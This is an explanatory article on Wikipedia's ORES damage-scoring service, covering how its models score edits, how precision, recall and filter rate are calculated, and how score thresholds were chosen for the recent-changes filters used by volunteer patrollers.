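# Wikipedia's ORES damage scores and the recent-changes filters: how machine predictions reach volunteer reviewers

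## How Wikipedia checks edits, and how a damage detector is judged

ORES (Objective Revision Evaluation Service) is a machine-learning service that scores Wikipedia edits. Each score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging, meaning that it makes the page worse. Aaron Halfaker led the development of ORES at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, and the service opened in 2015. From 2017, a set of filters on Wikipedia's list of recent edits (RCFilters) turned the scores into coloured flags that volunteers use to choose which edits to check. The filters do not undo edits, so a person still has to open an edit and decide whether to undo it.

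### Publishing first, checking afterwards

Anyone can change most pages of Wikipedia, with or without an account. On the English edition, a change goes live as soon as its author saves it, so all checking happens after readers can see it. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, put the number of edits to that edition at about 142,000 a day.

Volunteers do this checking. The Foundation's paid staff stay out of editorial decisions except in rare cases, such as content that breaks United States law. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) point out in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* that ordinary users do most of the moderation on Wikipedia by reviewing and undoing one another's edits. A volunteer who checks recent edits and undoes or repairs the bad ones is called a patroller.

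Patrollers mostly work from two lists. The recent-changes page shows the newest edits across the whole site, and Wikipedia's help page on recent changes recommends it for correcting mistakes and spotting vandalism. A watchlist shows the same kind of entry, but only for pages the editor has chosen to follow. Each entry links to a "diff", a comparison of the page before and after the edit. If the diff shows harm, the patroller can revert the edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. Wikipedia's page on cleaning up vandalism describes this routine as the "old school way" and warns that the number of edits arriving every second makes it hard.

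Some of what patrollers find is vandalism. Wikipedia's policy, as quoted on its page about avoiding the word "vandal", reserves that term for editing "deliberately intended to obstruct or defeat the project's purpose". Under the policy, a sincere attempt to improve an article is never vandalism, however badly it turns out. For example, a newcomer who breaks a table while correcting a date has made a damaging edit in good faith. Wikipedia's page on disruptive editing likewise says that good intentions do not reduce the harm, but that treating unclear cases as vandalism may drive people away, especially newcomers.

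The distinction matters for ORES because its damage model is meant to detect the broader category. A high score means that an edit probably makes the page worse, whether or not the author intended harm, so a patroller who takes it to mean "vandal" has misread it.

### The workload, and the tools before ORES

Halfaker and Geiger calculated how much work it would take to review every edit. People saved about 290,000 edits a day across all the language editions. At 10 edits a minute, a pace they call aggressive and fit only for catching blatant problems, patrollers would need 483 hours to review each day's edits. That would take about 240 volunteers working two hours a day, coordinated so that they do not keep opening the same edits.

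If a model first sets aside 90% of the edits as unlikely to be vandalism, reviewing the remaining tenth takes 48.3 hours, which 24 volunteers can manage. On a smaller wiki, one or two people could do the patrolling part-time and still have time for other things.

This sum depends mostly on the 90% figure. Halfaker and Geiger claim only that the remaining tenth contains almost all of the most blatant vandalism, the sort that embarrasses Wikipedia if a reader sees it. Subtler damage may well be in the nine-tenths that nobody opens. The number of edits is also less certain than the sum suggests. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) gives an average of around 16 edited pages per second, or nearly 1.4 million a day, which would raise the unfiltered reviewing time to about 2,300 hours. The 2020 figure rests on a Wikimedia count of user edits, so the two numbers probably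 measure different things. Volunteers could not read every diff at either volume.

Patrollers felt the shortage. English Wikipedia stopped letting new editors create articles directly, ostensibly to reduce the work for the people who check them. Wikimedia also recorded in a task on its public issue tracker that editors had trouble working out which edits in the incoming "firehose" to check first.

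Other tools tried to help with that before ORES. ClueBot NG, a bot, uses a machine-learning model to find vandalism on English Wikipedia and remove it without human review. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that fully automatic systems are too uncertain about most cases, so communities trust them only with the clearest ones. People review the rest, with programs such as Huggle. In a talk that the German hacker association CCC transcribed, the speaker said Huggle shows the edits most likely to be vandalism first. STiki, a similar program, also used a classifier to choose which edits its users saw.

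Halfaker and Geiger report that patrollers with machine assistance respond within about five seconds of an edit, and that most damaging edits are removed within seconds of being saved. When the automated systems went down, human patrollers had more to do and readers were more likely to see vandalism, which is fairly good evidence that these systems contributed substantially.

These systems were also few, and hard for others to build on. Halfaker and Geiger count only three projects in the 15 years before ORES that served live predictions for at least one whole language edition. All three started on English Wikipedia, and only Huggle supported other languages. Each model was tied to the interface its makers intended it for. STiki's developer opened its scores to other programmers for a while, but the system scored only edits made while it was running, which left gaps. Most tools had no predictions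 at all, the ORES developers write in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Studies*. ORES separated prediction from interface design by supplying scores to anyone who asked and letting others decide what to build with them.

### What fast reverting did to newcomers

Faster review had a harmful effect that took some years to notice. Halfaker and Geiger summarise research that starts with Wikipedia's exponential growth between 2005 and 2007. Editors who could no longer keep up by hand turned to prediction models and to template warnings, ready-made messages that a patroller can post on a user's page with a click. New editors who made mistakes had once been likely to hear from a person, but now their edits were reverted within seconds and they received a template warning. According to Halfaker and Geiger, this change "has caused a steady decline" in the number of people editing.

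TeBlunthuis and colleagues write more cautiously that high rates of sanctioning *can help explain* the decline. Halfaker is an author of both papers, so the difference in wording probably matters. Newcomers whose work is removed are less likely to keep editing, especially when nobody explains why, and this finding looks firmer than the claim about the whole site. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues also cite earlier work by Halfaker in which people who had been reverted went on to make better contributions. Reverting teaches some people and drives off others, and well-meaning newcomers who get no explanation are likely to be among those who leave.

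In 2020, Halfaker and Geiger still described Wikipedia's quality-control processes as often hostile and largely unchanged after more than a decade, despite targeted efforts to support new editors. Almost all the early tools were built by or for self-described vandal fighters, who wanted to remove bad edits quickly, while software for mentoring lagged well behind.

So it takes more than one number to measure how often a damage detector misses damage, which then reaches readers, and how often it sends patrollers to check good edits, including some by people on their first day.

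### From a score to a flag

To turn a score into a yes-or-no answer, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system flags an edit. When The Signpost (2015), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, introduced the service to readers, it printed sample damaging scores of 0.834 for one edit and 0.049 for another. Almost any sensible threshold would flag the first edit and pass the second, but the many edits that score in between are harder to classify.

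In *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, an August 2017 post on Wikimedia's developer site, Halfaker wrote that a score such as 0.834 is a useful measure of the model's confidence. He warned tool developers against reading it as an 83.4% chance that the edit is damaging. He also wrote that the score does not predict how the model will do on a stream of new edits. To estimate that, developers have to fix a threshold, run the model on edits whose right answers are known, and count how many it classifies correctly.

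Halfaker and Geiger report such a count for English Wikipedia. The model learned from labelled edits and was tested on 19,445 others of the same kind, of which 743 were damaging and 18,702 were harmless. Using the service's built-in yes-or-no prediction, it flagged 412 of the damaging edits and missed 331. It also flagged 713 harmless ones. In total, it flagged 1,125 edits and left 18,320 unflagged.

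All the common measures are calculated from those few numbers. The definitions below follow the documentation of revscoring, the code library that ORES runs on.

| Measure | What it answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of flagged edits are damaging? | 412 ÷ 1,125 | 36.6% |
| Recall | What share of damaging edits does the model flag? | 412 ÷ 743 | 55.5% |
| False-positive rate | What share of harmless edits does the model flag? | 713 ÷ 18,702 | 3.8% |
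| Filter rate | What share of all edits goes unflagged? | 18,320 ÷ 19,445 | 94.2% |
| Accuracy | What share of the model's answers are right? | 18,401 ÷ 19,445 | 94.6% |

(Anyone who looks these up should trust the formula for the false-positive rate over the sentence above it. The documentation describes the rate as the share of harmless items that the model does *not* match, which is the opposite.)

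Patrollers notice precision. A patroller who opened all 1,125 flagged edits would find damage in a little more than a third of them. That is too low to treat a flag as a verdict, but rather good for suggesting where to look, because less than 4% of all edits in the same set are damaging.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless edits that the model wrongly flagged. The 713 mistakes were 3.8% of harmless edits but 63% of all flags. Harmless edits outnumber damaging ones by about 25 to 1, so even a small share of them can exceed the number of damaging edits the model correctly flagged.

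In an analysis of edits from August 2024 to September 2025, Wikimedia looked for the threshold on each wiki that would give the newer revert-risk model a false-positive rate of 15%. On a wiki where 3.4% of edits are bad, a model with that false-positive rate would have a precision of at most 19%, even if it flagged every bad edit. At least four-fifths of its flags would fall on good edits.

There is a trade-off between recall and the filter rate. At this setting the filter rate is excellent, since a patroller can skip 94% of the stream, but the skipped part contains the 331 missed edits. About 1.8% of the skipped edits are damaging, compared with 3.8% of the whole stream. A patroller who reviews only flagged edits therefore misses almost half the damaging ones.

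Accuracy is close to useless for judging a damage detector. A program that never flags anything would be right about all 18,702 harmless edits and wrong about all 743 damaging ones, for an accuracy of 96.2%. The real model scores 94.6%, so by accuracy alone it is worse than a program with a recall of zero, which catches no damage at all. When damaging edits are rare, a program can earn a high accuracy by never flagging any, while a model that tries to find them loses accuracy with each false alarm.

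### Why the service reports a precision of 0.34

The table gives a precision of 36.6%, or 0.37. The statistics that ORES published for the same model and test set give 0.34, but neither figure is a mistake.

A test sample need not contain damage in the same proportion as the live stream of edits, and this one evidently did not. People who build a model for ORES can therefore supply a population rate, their figure for how common damage is among live edits. *How to train a model*, the guide to the companion training software editquality, includes this rate in its sample settings, set to 4.05% for an invented wiki. Before computing any of the measures, revscoring's code rescales the test counts so that damaging edits make up the supplied share of the total. It then calculates precision from the adjusted counts.

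The extract that Halfaker and Geiger print omits the population rate of damaging edits for English Wikipedia, but working backwards from the published precision of 0.34 gives about 3.4%, compared with 3.8% in the sample. Adjusting the sample to that rate reduces the damaging edits from 743 to about 665 and the correct flags from 412 to 369. The number of harmless edits rises slightly, which increases the false alarms from 713 to 716. Precision is then 369 ÷ (369 + 716), or 0.34.

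Other published numbers are consistent with a damage rate of 3.4%. The service reports that 98.4% of the edits it passes as harmless are harmless. The adjusted counts also give 98.4%, while the raw counts give 98.2%. The damage rate can be calculated independently from the statistics for an English Wikipedia damage model in Halfaker's post of August 2017. Multiplying precision by the share of edits flagged and dividing by recall again gives 3.4%. This fits the looser statement in *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, the help page for the filters, that fewer than 5 in 100 edits are problem edits.

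Recall stays at 55.5% and the false-positive rate at 3.8% whatever the share of damaging edits, because recall is calculated only from damaging edits and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. Precision depends heavily on that share. With the same recall and false-positive rate, this model's precision would be about 13% on a wiki where 1% of edits are damaging and about 62% on one where 10% are. Patrollers on the first wiki would conclude that the model was bad and patrollers on the second that it was pretty good, even though it behaved identically on both. Comparing precision between two language editions is therefore not very informative unless one also knows what share of edits are damaging in each.

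### Moving the threshold

All the figures so far are for one threshold. At a lower threshold, the model flags more of the damaging edits and more of the harmless ones. Recall and the false-positive rate therefore rise, the filter rate falls, and precision usually falls too.

Halfaker's 2017 post shows how much more reviewing it takes to catch most of the damage. He asked for a threshold that would catch at least 90% of damaging edits on English Wikipedia while leaving as few edits as possible to review. The result was 0.093, far below what anyone reading scores as percentages would have chosen. Recall was 90.1%, but precision fell to 13.4%, and the model flagged 20.6% of harmless edits. The filter rate was 77%, which left 23% of edits to review, although Halfaker writes that patrollers will review "less than 1/5th". The model in the post may be a different version from the one in the table,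 so the comparison is rough, but catching nine-tenths of the damage instead of a bit over half clearly meant more edits to review, roughly four times as many.

Accuracy at this threshold was 79.7%, about 17 percentage points lower than if no edits were flagged. This threshold is still the better of the two settings for a patroller who wants to miss as little damage as possible.

At 10 edits a minute, reviewing the 142,000 daily edits to English Wikipedia takes about 237 hours. A filter that removed 90% of them from review would leave 24 hours of work. The filter Halfaker measured would leave 54 hours if set to catch 90% of all damage, including the less blatant kind.

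## 2015 to 2016: How ORES scores an edit

ORES normally scores an edit after its author saves it. Saving creates a new version of the page, called a revision, and Wikipedia's software gives it a unique number. *Objective Revision Evaluation Service/What*, an introduction to the service, uses revision 642215410 on English Wikipedia as an example. The editor had written "LLAMAS GROW ON TREES", and ORES gave the edit a "damaging" score of 0.953.

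### Requesting a score

A program gets that score by opening a web address that contains the wiki's name, the revision number and the model's name, in this case "damaging". The Register (2015) described the service at its launch as an API, an interface through which one program can get data from another. Patrollers mostly let a tool such as Huggle make the request, although Halfaker and Geiger have met users with little or no programming experience who type the address into a browser and read the answer. The Signpost reported in February 2015 that people could also load a model with the project's code library and score edits in batches themselves.

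A revision number only identifies an edit, so ORES first has to fetch the data it needs to score it. One group of worker processes gets this data from Wikipedia's API. For a damage score, the data includes the text before and after the edit and some details of the editor's account. These workers then queue the job for a second group, which calculates the score. The team can add or remove workers of either kind as demand changes, and the service keeps running if a server fails.

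### Turning an edit into numbers

Software first reduces the llama edit to a list of counts, measurements and yes-or-no values, known as features, and the damage model works only from that list. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* summarises the features as bad words and informal words, plus metadata about the page, the edit and the user.

Halfaker, under the username halfak (2018), posted sample output that shows how detailed these features are. Six of the seven entries are the decrease, the increase and the net change in the number of English "bad words", first as counts and then as proportions. The seventh is −6, which means the number of English dictionary words fell by six.

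Model builders pick features from revscoring, the library that ORES runs on. The library groups features into collections, including one for page text and one for the time between events. The documentation for the text collection starts with the number of characters an edit adds or removes. An early release, *A set of utilities for generating quality scores for MediaWiki revisions*, also has features for the time of the edit and the editor's comment.

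| What the feature describes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Choice of words | Bad words, informal words and dictionary words that the edit adds or removes |
| Amount and form of text | Characters added or removed, words in capitals added |
| Circumstances of the edit | Hour of the day, day of the week, whether the author wrote a comment |
| The editor | Whether the editor has an account, how old the account is, whether it belongs to a bot |

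The damaging models use the word-based features, registration and account age. The library offers the other examples as options, and each wiki's model uses its own selection.

The llama edit contains no swear words, so a list of bad words would have missed it. All four of its words are also in the dictionary. Its high score must come from something else, perhaps the capitals or information about the editor. None of the features measures whether a claim is true, so a false date in a tidy sentence may well get a low score, even though it could do more harm than the llama edit.

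The contentious features are the ones about the editor. Revscoring counts an editor whose user ID is 0 as unregistered. According to a thread on Wikimedia's issue tracker, the "damaging" model kept using this feature after a change of method reduced the bias against unregistered editors. The same change to the same page can therefore get a different score depending on who makes it.

### Where the labels come from

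A model can only learn which combinations of features go with damage from edits that people have already sorted into damaging and harmless. For English Wikipedia, volunteers sorted a sample of about 20,000 edits from 2015.

Volunteers labeled edits in Wiki Labels, an interface that the ORES team built for the purpose. A volunteer asks for a batch of edits, looks at each change and fills in a short form with questions such as "Is this edit damaging?" Unlike most tools for reviewing edits, Wiki Labels does not show who made the change. Halfaker and Geiger wanted to reduce implicit bias against certain kinds of editors, but they concede that hiding the name does not address bias against certain kinds of content.

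The volunteers judge only the text of each edit, with the editor's name hidden, but the training software then adds details about the editor as features. If the volunteers have marked a larger share of unregistered editors' edits as damaging, the model learns to give an edit a higher score when its author has no account. This may improve the predictions on average, but a careful unregistered editor gets a higher score because of other people's edits.

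The training software can also automatically label edits from established editors, such as administrators, as harmless, so that volunteers only have to label the rest. These automatic labels are usually right, but they are based on the editor's standing, without anyone checking the text.

Labelling edits takes a lot of volunteer work. Halfaker and Geiger write that some models need tens of thousands of examples, and the people who request a model have to help recruit volunteers from their own wiki. Past reverts take much less work to collect, since every wiki already records them. ORES offered a model trained on that record, which predicts whether someone will revert an edit. The service's documentation says this "basic support" assumes that most damaging edits get reverted and harmless ones do not. The documentation also gives the main objection, that editors revert many edits for reasons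 other than damage. For example, two people who disagree about the wording of a sentence may repeatedly revert each other without either of them damaging the page.

When Halfaker and his colleague Dario Taraborelli introduced ORES, they complained that Huggle, STiki and ClueBot had encouraged people to reject newcomers' edits as if they were all in bad faith, The Register reported. Reverts from those years include the results of that habit, which is another reason to distrust them as training data. A model that learned from them would treat hasty reverts of newcomers as correct and recommend more of them. Fresh labels from volunteers who cannot see the editor's name are a reasonable way to avoid this, though they still depend on what those volunteers consider damaging.

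### Why there are two models

The team learned from its first conversations with patrollers that ORES needed to predict more than whether an edit was damaging. Patrollers already distinguished vandalism from good-faith mistakes and wanted to reply to the mistakes carefully and constructively.

The Wiki Labels form asked volunteers to judge damage and good faith separately, and the team trained a model on each set of answers. A tool can combine the two scores so that someone who wants to help newcomers can look for edits that are probably damaging but probably made in good faith, while a vandal fighter can look for damaging edits with a low good-faith score.

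The labels suggest that separating damage from bad faith was worth the effort. In Wikimedia's *Produce tables of stats for damaging and goodfaith models*, a discussion from September 2016, Halfaker reports that volunteers had marked 807 of 20,000 English edits as damaging but only 527 as bad-faith. Even if every bad-faith edit was also damaging, at least 280 of the 807, or just over a third, were well-meant, and a patroller who treated all damaging edits as vandalism would have misjudged them.

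Predicting intent is difficult, though. The lowest cut-off in Halfaker's table is a good-faith score of 0.05. Volunteers judged about a third of the edits below it to be in good faith, so a low score is a weak basis for accusing anyone of bad faith. Only 7% of the bad-faith edits scored that low.

### How 700 small trees produce one score

Halfaker and Geiger publish the steps for building the English damaging model. The software downloads the volunteers' labels, computes the features of each edit, trains the model and saves it to a file. It also cross-validates the model by repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on the rest. The published steps also confirm the damage rate of about 3.4% in the live stream. The code and the labels are public, so anyone can rebuild the model and check it.

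The result is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. A hypothetical tree might first test whether the editor has an account and then, for unregistered editors, whether the edit adds more than three words in capitals. A positive number at the end point raises the score, and a negative number lowers it. The English model allows at most seven tests in a row, so no tree has more than 128 end points.

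One such tree would be a crude judge of edits. Boosting builds a long series of them, each of which corrects some of the errors that remain:

1. Every edit in the training data starts with the same value.
2. The software compares the current scores with the volunteers' labels. It builds a tree that raises the values of damaging edits with low scores and lowers those of harmless edits with high scores.
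3. It adds only 1% of that tree's correction to the running totals, so no single tree has much influence.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until there are 700 trees.

To score a new edit, ORES puts its features through all 700 trees and adds the resulting numbers to the starting value. The total can be any number, positive or negative, so the last step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

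score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a total of 2.2 becomes 0.90, and a total of 3 becomes 0.953, which is the llama edit's score. A total of −3 becomes 0.047. The curve flattens far from zero, so a correction that would change a doubtful edit's score by several hundredths hardly changes the score of an obvious one.

The first ORES models were linear support vector machines, which in effect multiply each feature of an edit by a fixed weight and add up the results. Editing without an account therefore counts for the same amount in every edit. By September 2016, the English damaging model used boosted trees, which can make that feature count for a lot in one edit and almost nothing in another, depending on the other features.

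The service returns the result as a short text file called the score document. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES & notes* (2016) shows one for revision 12345678 of English Wikipedia. It contains the yes-or-no prediction, which is "false", and a probability for each answer, 0.714 for "false" and 0.286 for "true". The damaging score is the probability of "true", but readers can easily take the probability of "false" instead. In an example from Halfaker and Geiger, the prediction is "false" with a confidence of 0.90, so the damaging score is 0.10.

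### Why 0.9 does not mean nine in ten

A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of damage, as Halfaker warns in his post on Wikimedia's developer site, although the score document calls these numbers probabilities.

With his figures from September 2016, one can check how far off that reading would be. They give the English model's precision and recall at ten thresholds, which is enough to calculate how many of the 20,000 edits fell between any two thresholds and how many of those were damaging.

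| Damaging score | Share of edits that were damaging |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | About 1% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | About 8% |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | About 26% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | About 52% |
| Above 0.95 | All of them (about 44 edits) |

An edit with a score of around 0.9 was about as likely to be harmless as damaging, and one with a score of around 0.5 was almost certainly harmless, so the score can't be read as the probability of damage. The scores still rank edits sensibly, because the share of damaging edits rises with the score. A patroller who starts with the highest scores will find damage much faster than one who opens edits at random.

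Turning scores into true probabilities requires calibration, in which developers compare scores with outcomes and adjust the scale. Halfaker wrote in the same discussion that calibration had not been on the team's agenda. He also thought the weights the team used in training were probably making the scores less accurate as probabilities. These weights make each damaging edit count for more, so that the model does not classify nearly every edit as harmless.

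If such weights made the 807 damaging edits count as much in total as the 19,193 harmless ones, a score of 0.5 would mean that an edit looked equally typical of both groups. Harmless edits are about 24 times as common, so by a rough calculation only about 4% of edits with that score would be damaging. The actual share was 8%, which is the same order of magnitude. At a score of 0.9, the same reasoning gives 27%, well below the actual 52%, so the weights are not the whole explanation.

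A score's exact value also depends partly on chance. In August 2016, Halfaker announced that the team had retrained its models on the same data, and that scores would change because the learning method has a random element. The damaging score of revision 12345678 fell from 0.286 to 0.180, a drop of more than a third. Halfaker called the change slight, and most tools would have treated the edit the same way, but a tool with a threshold of 0.2 would have stopped flagging it.

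The randomness probably comes from the way the software builds each tree. Wikimedia's *Add basic bad word check to Wikidata feature set* lists the full settings of a related model for Wikidata, the Foundation's database of facts. With these settings, the software considers only a random selection of features at each test in a tree. The settings do not fix the random choices, so two training runs produce different trees. The English model limits the selection in the same way.

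Each score document therefore includes the model's version number. Halfaker advised developers who store scores to discard them when that number changes. The llama edit, for example, has a probability of 0.241 in sample output from the library's early release, but received 0.953 elsewhere. The yes-or-no prediction beside the lower score is still "True", so an edit evidently did not need a score above 0.5 to count as positive in that version.

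### Fast enough for live patrolling

Patrollers with machine assistance respond to an edit within about five seconds, so a score that takes ten seconds is of little use to them. In one week of April 2018, ORES took a median of 1.1 seconds to calculate a score from scratch. Three-quarters of responses took no more than 1.2 seconds, and 95% no more than 1.9. These times include fetching the data, computing the features, running the model and sending back the score.

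The ORES team gave up some accuracy for speed. Halfaker and Geiger mention a neural network that predicts article quality better than their own model, but they did not adopt it because it takes far longer to run.

ORES answers about 80% of requests from a cache of recent scores, each stored under a name made up of the wiki, the revision number and the model. It can return a cached score in about 50 milliseconds. To fill the cache in advance, ORES monitors the stream of new edits and starts scoring nearly every one without waiting for a request, so the score is often ready by the time a patroller's tool requests it. If cached scores take 50 milliseconds and the rest take 1.1 seconds, the average wait is about a quarter of a second.

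Several tools often request the same score just after an edit. Because these requests share a name, ORES calculates the score only once. For large jobs, it fetches the data for many edits together, which makes them up to five times as fast. A researcher can get tens of millions of scores in under a day without slowing the service much for patrollers.

Scoring edits in advance means computing some scores that no one will use. Requests from ORES's own advance scoring outnumbered known requests from outside tools by about ten to one, so many of those scores probably went unused. By 2020 ORES needed 292 processor cores and about a terabyte of memory. Few volunteers could pay for that, which helps explain why so few projects before ORES had offered live predictions for a whole wiki.

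### Changing one feature at a time

ORES works out each feature from the data it depends on, so the number of references, for example, comes from the text of the article. The developers organised the code so that several features could share the same data, purely for efficiency. Users then began asking how to score edits before saving them and how to find out why an edit had received its score. The team realised that this structure would also let users replace any feature, or the data behind it, with a value of their own, a technique called feature injection.

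Halfaker and Geiger show how an editor's registration status affects an ORES score by sending two requests for the same edit. The damaging score is 0.061 when they set the feature for an unregistered editor to "false" and 0.088 when they set it to "true". Nothing else about the edit differs, so the lack of an account raises the score by 0.027, or more than 40%.

Neither score is close to a prediction of damage, and Halfaker and Geiger present the example only as a demonstration, but the difference can still matter to the editor. In 2017, Halfaker found that a threshold of 0.093 would catch 90% of damaging edits on English Wikipedia. A patroller using that threshold with this model would have seen an edit with a slightly higher starting score in the review queue if its author was unregistered, but not if the author was registered.

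This kind of test can understate or overstate the real difference between registered and unregistered editors. Someone without an account has no registration date, so changing the registration feature but not the account's age gives the model a combination that no real edit would have. Injection is good at showing that a feature matters, but measuring how much worse unregistered editors fare in practice also requires their actual edits.

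Researchers also used injection to score edits made through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, as though newly registered editors had saved them. Sage Ross of the Wiki Education Foundation, which supports students who edit Wikipedia as coursework, used it with the article quality model. His tool requested the predicted quality of a student's draft, then requested it again as if the draft had one more heading, image or citation, and suggested whichever change raised the prediction most.

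In 2023, users found that the replacement for the ORES servers did not support feature injection. A reply in Wikimedia's *Feature injection does not appear to work in ores-legacy* explains that, from the traffic, hardly anyone seemed to use it, and Ross confirmed that his tool no longer used it. But traffic is a poor measure of the loss, because an auditor may need only a few dozen requests to find a fault in a model.

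### Scores without an interface

ORES has no patrolling screen of its own, though Halfaker and Geiger could have built one. Halfaker had already helped make a newcomer-mentoring tool that used STiki's scores. That experience persuaded them that other people would find new uses for predictions if they had access to them.

Running a live model took skill, free time and servers. The few people who had all three designed their tools around their own idea of what patrolling was for. With a shared source of scores, someone who cared about welcoming newcomers only had to write the interface. Ross's tool for students is the best evidence that this worked, because the team had never thought of it.

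The separation also made the scores more acceptable to editors who did not want them. When two volunteers asked for an article-quality model for Dutch Wikipedia, other editors at first responded very negatively. They doubted that an algorithm could measure the qualities they cared about, and they did not want a model with English Wikipedia's standards. Support grew when they learned that the model could use their own quality scale. According to Halfaker and Geiger, the deciding factor was that adding the model to ORES would not change what anyone saw on screen unless the community decided it should. The Dutch editors then approved a trial.

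The team had to approve every model before it went into service, and it could change or remove any of them. It also judged which requests were feasible and helped collect the labels and design the features. Halfaker and Geiger admit that this made them stronger gatekeepers than they had first intended. They turned down several requests for a plagiarism detector, mainly because it would have needed an enormous database of copyrighted text. The team was also too small to build everything people wanted, with never more than three paid staff and three volunteers at a time.

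The ORES team had much less control over how others used its scores. The developers could have required every user to apply for a key and revoked the keys of those who misused the service, but they chose to answer requests from anyone. Without asking the team, a volunteer could write a bot that reverted every edit scoring above some threshold, and it was up to that wiki's editors to stop the bot if the threshold was a bad one.

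## 2016 to 2017: How a score becomes a flag

In October 2016, the Wikimedia Foundation's Collaboration Team began redesigning the recent-changes page so that patrollers could filter it by ORES's predictions. Halfaker and Geiger write that the developers and designers soon needed to know how high a score should trigger a flag. The solution was to set a target result for each flag, such as catching at least 90% of damaging edits, and have software find the score that achieves it on the model's test data.

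### Why the levels have targets

A fixed score threshold goes out of date when the ORES team retrains a model. *Automatically adjust ORES threshold settings when ORES models are updated*, a task on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public issue tracker, includes the test results for version 0.1.2 of English Wikipedia's damage model. That version caught 90% of damaging edits at a threshold of 0.173. By August 2017, the threshold for the same result was 0.148 for the model in service and 0.093 for a newer build on a test server. A tool that stayed at 0.173 would have missed more damage after each change, and its users would probably not have noticed.

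Each target is the highest possible value of one measure, given a minimum for another. ORES initially offered three targets. In the August 2017 Wikimedia post, Halfaker explains roughly what each one means.

| Name in ORES | What it asks for | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `filter_rate_at_recall(min_recall=0.9)` | Catch at least 90% of damage and leave as few edits as possible to review | Needs review |
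| `filter_rate_at_recall(min_recall=0.75)` | Catch at least 75% of damage and leave as few edits as possible to review | Likely damaging |
| `recall_at_precision(min_precision=0.9)` | Be right in at least 90% of flags and catch as much damage as possible | Almost certainly damaging |

To find the threshold, the software goes through the possible values and discards those that miss the minimum. Raising a threshold can only lower recall and raise the filter rate, so the best remaining value is always at one end:

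- threshold for 90% recall = the largest *t* for which recall(*t*) ≥ 0.9
- threshold for 90% precision = the smallest *t* for which precision(*t*) ≥ 0.9

A recall target therefore fixes how much damage goes unflagged, while the number of false alarms can vary. With a precision target, how often a flag is right is fixed, but a weak model may miss most of the damage.

The names confused even the people who used them. In version 0.1.2, the strictest of the three was called `recall_at_fpr(max_fpr=0.1)`, which should mean a false-positive rate of no more than 10%. The model's built-in yes-or-no prediction had a false-positive rate of 10.2% on the same test data and caught 74.5% of the damage, so a 10% limit should have given a similar recall. The reported recall was only 7.2%, at a threshold of 0.959. The statistic probably limited the share of *flags* that were wrong, which is the same as requiring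 90% precision. When the Collaboration Team later tried to trace the origin of its strictest setting, one member found "fpr=0.1" in an old task and admitted not knowing what it meant.

Filter rate caused a similar misunderstanding. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add more values to test_stats*, the developers noticed that filter rate differed from precision and asked for both. The ORES team cared more about filter rate and the filter designers cared more about precision, and the two groups then argued about it for months.

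### The levels of November 2016

The designers wanted names for the filter levels that made sense to someone unfamiliar with precision or recall. On 1 November 2016, Wikimedia Phabricator (2016) listed four levels for the quality of an edit and three for its author's intent. The team then used Halfaker's figures for English Wikipedia to choose score ranges for these levels in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fine-tune and finalize ORES score ranges for the Quality and Intent filters*.

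| Level | Damaging score | Precision | Recall | What the description promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely good | 0 to 0.55 | 98.7% | 92.7% of good edits | Almost all problem-free edits |
| May have problems | 0.16 to 1 | 14.9% | 91.1% of damaging edits | Most damaging edits |
| Likely have problems | 0.75 to 1 | 43% | 46% of damaging edits | Half of damaging edits |
| Very likely have problems | 0.94 to 1 | 90% | 8.3% of damaging edits | The most obvious 10% |

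The three "problems" levels are nested, so an edit scoring 0.96 is in all three and one scoring 0.8 is in the wider two. "Very likely good" runs up to 0.55 and "may have problems" starts at 0.16, so an edit scoring 0.3 gets both labels. The labels don't contradict each other, because roughly one in seven edits in "may have problems" is damaging and the rest are fine.

The team chose the widest level for its recall of at least 90% and accepted its low precision. The designers called the compromise level, "Likely have problems", the "mama bear" setting and noted that it was popular in testing.

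The strictest level took longer to settle. It was first described as catching "the most obvious 30%" of damaging edits. Halfaker calculated that catching 30% would require a threshold of about 0.846, at which only 55% of flagged edits would be damaging. The designers had reserved the words "very likely" and "highly accurate" for a precision of about 90%. He calculated that this precision would require a threshold of 0.94, which would catch 8.3% of damaging edits.

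Joe Matazzoni, who wrote the specification for the filters, liked neither option. A precision of 55% seemed to him too close to the 43% for "likely", while a recall of 8.3% would give fewer than four hits on a page of 500 edits (about two, if 4% of edits are damaging, as in Halfaker's sample). He would have accepted a precision of 80%, or even 66%, in return for more hits. Halfaker answered that 55% was already 22 times better than chance and suggested letting users decide. The multiple is closer to 14, given the 4% in his sample, but the suggestion was sensible. Nobody in the discussion had evidence of how patrollers would interpret "very likely".

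The team kept the 90% precision target but lowered the share of damaging edits it promised to catch from 30% to 10%. Setting the threshold was difficult partly because precision rose from 56% at a score of 0.85 to 100% at 0.95, so moving the threshold by 0.01 changed the result a lot.

The intent levels use the good-faith score, on which a low number suggests bad faith. On English Wikipedia, "very likely good faith" covered scores from 0.35 up, and 98.9% of the edits it flagged were in good faith. "May be bad faith" covered scores up to 0.65. It caught 77% of bad-faith edits, and 18.8% of the edits it flagged were in bad faith. "Likely bad faith" covered scores up to 0.15. It caught 26% of bad-faith edits, and about half of the edits it flagged were in bad faith. The designers left out a "very likely bad faith" level because no reasonable setting existed for it.

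### How the wiki software asks for thresholds

These score ranges applied to only one wiki and would last only until the next retraining. A follow-up task on Wikimedia Phabricator listed eight wikis that needed ranges of their own, including the Persian, Polish and Turkish Wikipedias and Wikidata. Updating them all by hand would have been tedious and error-prone.

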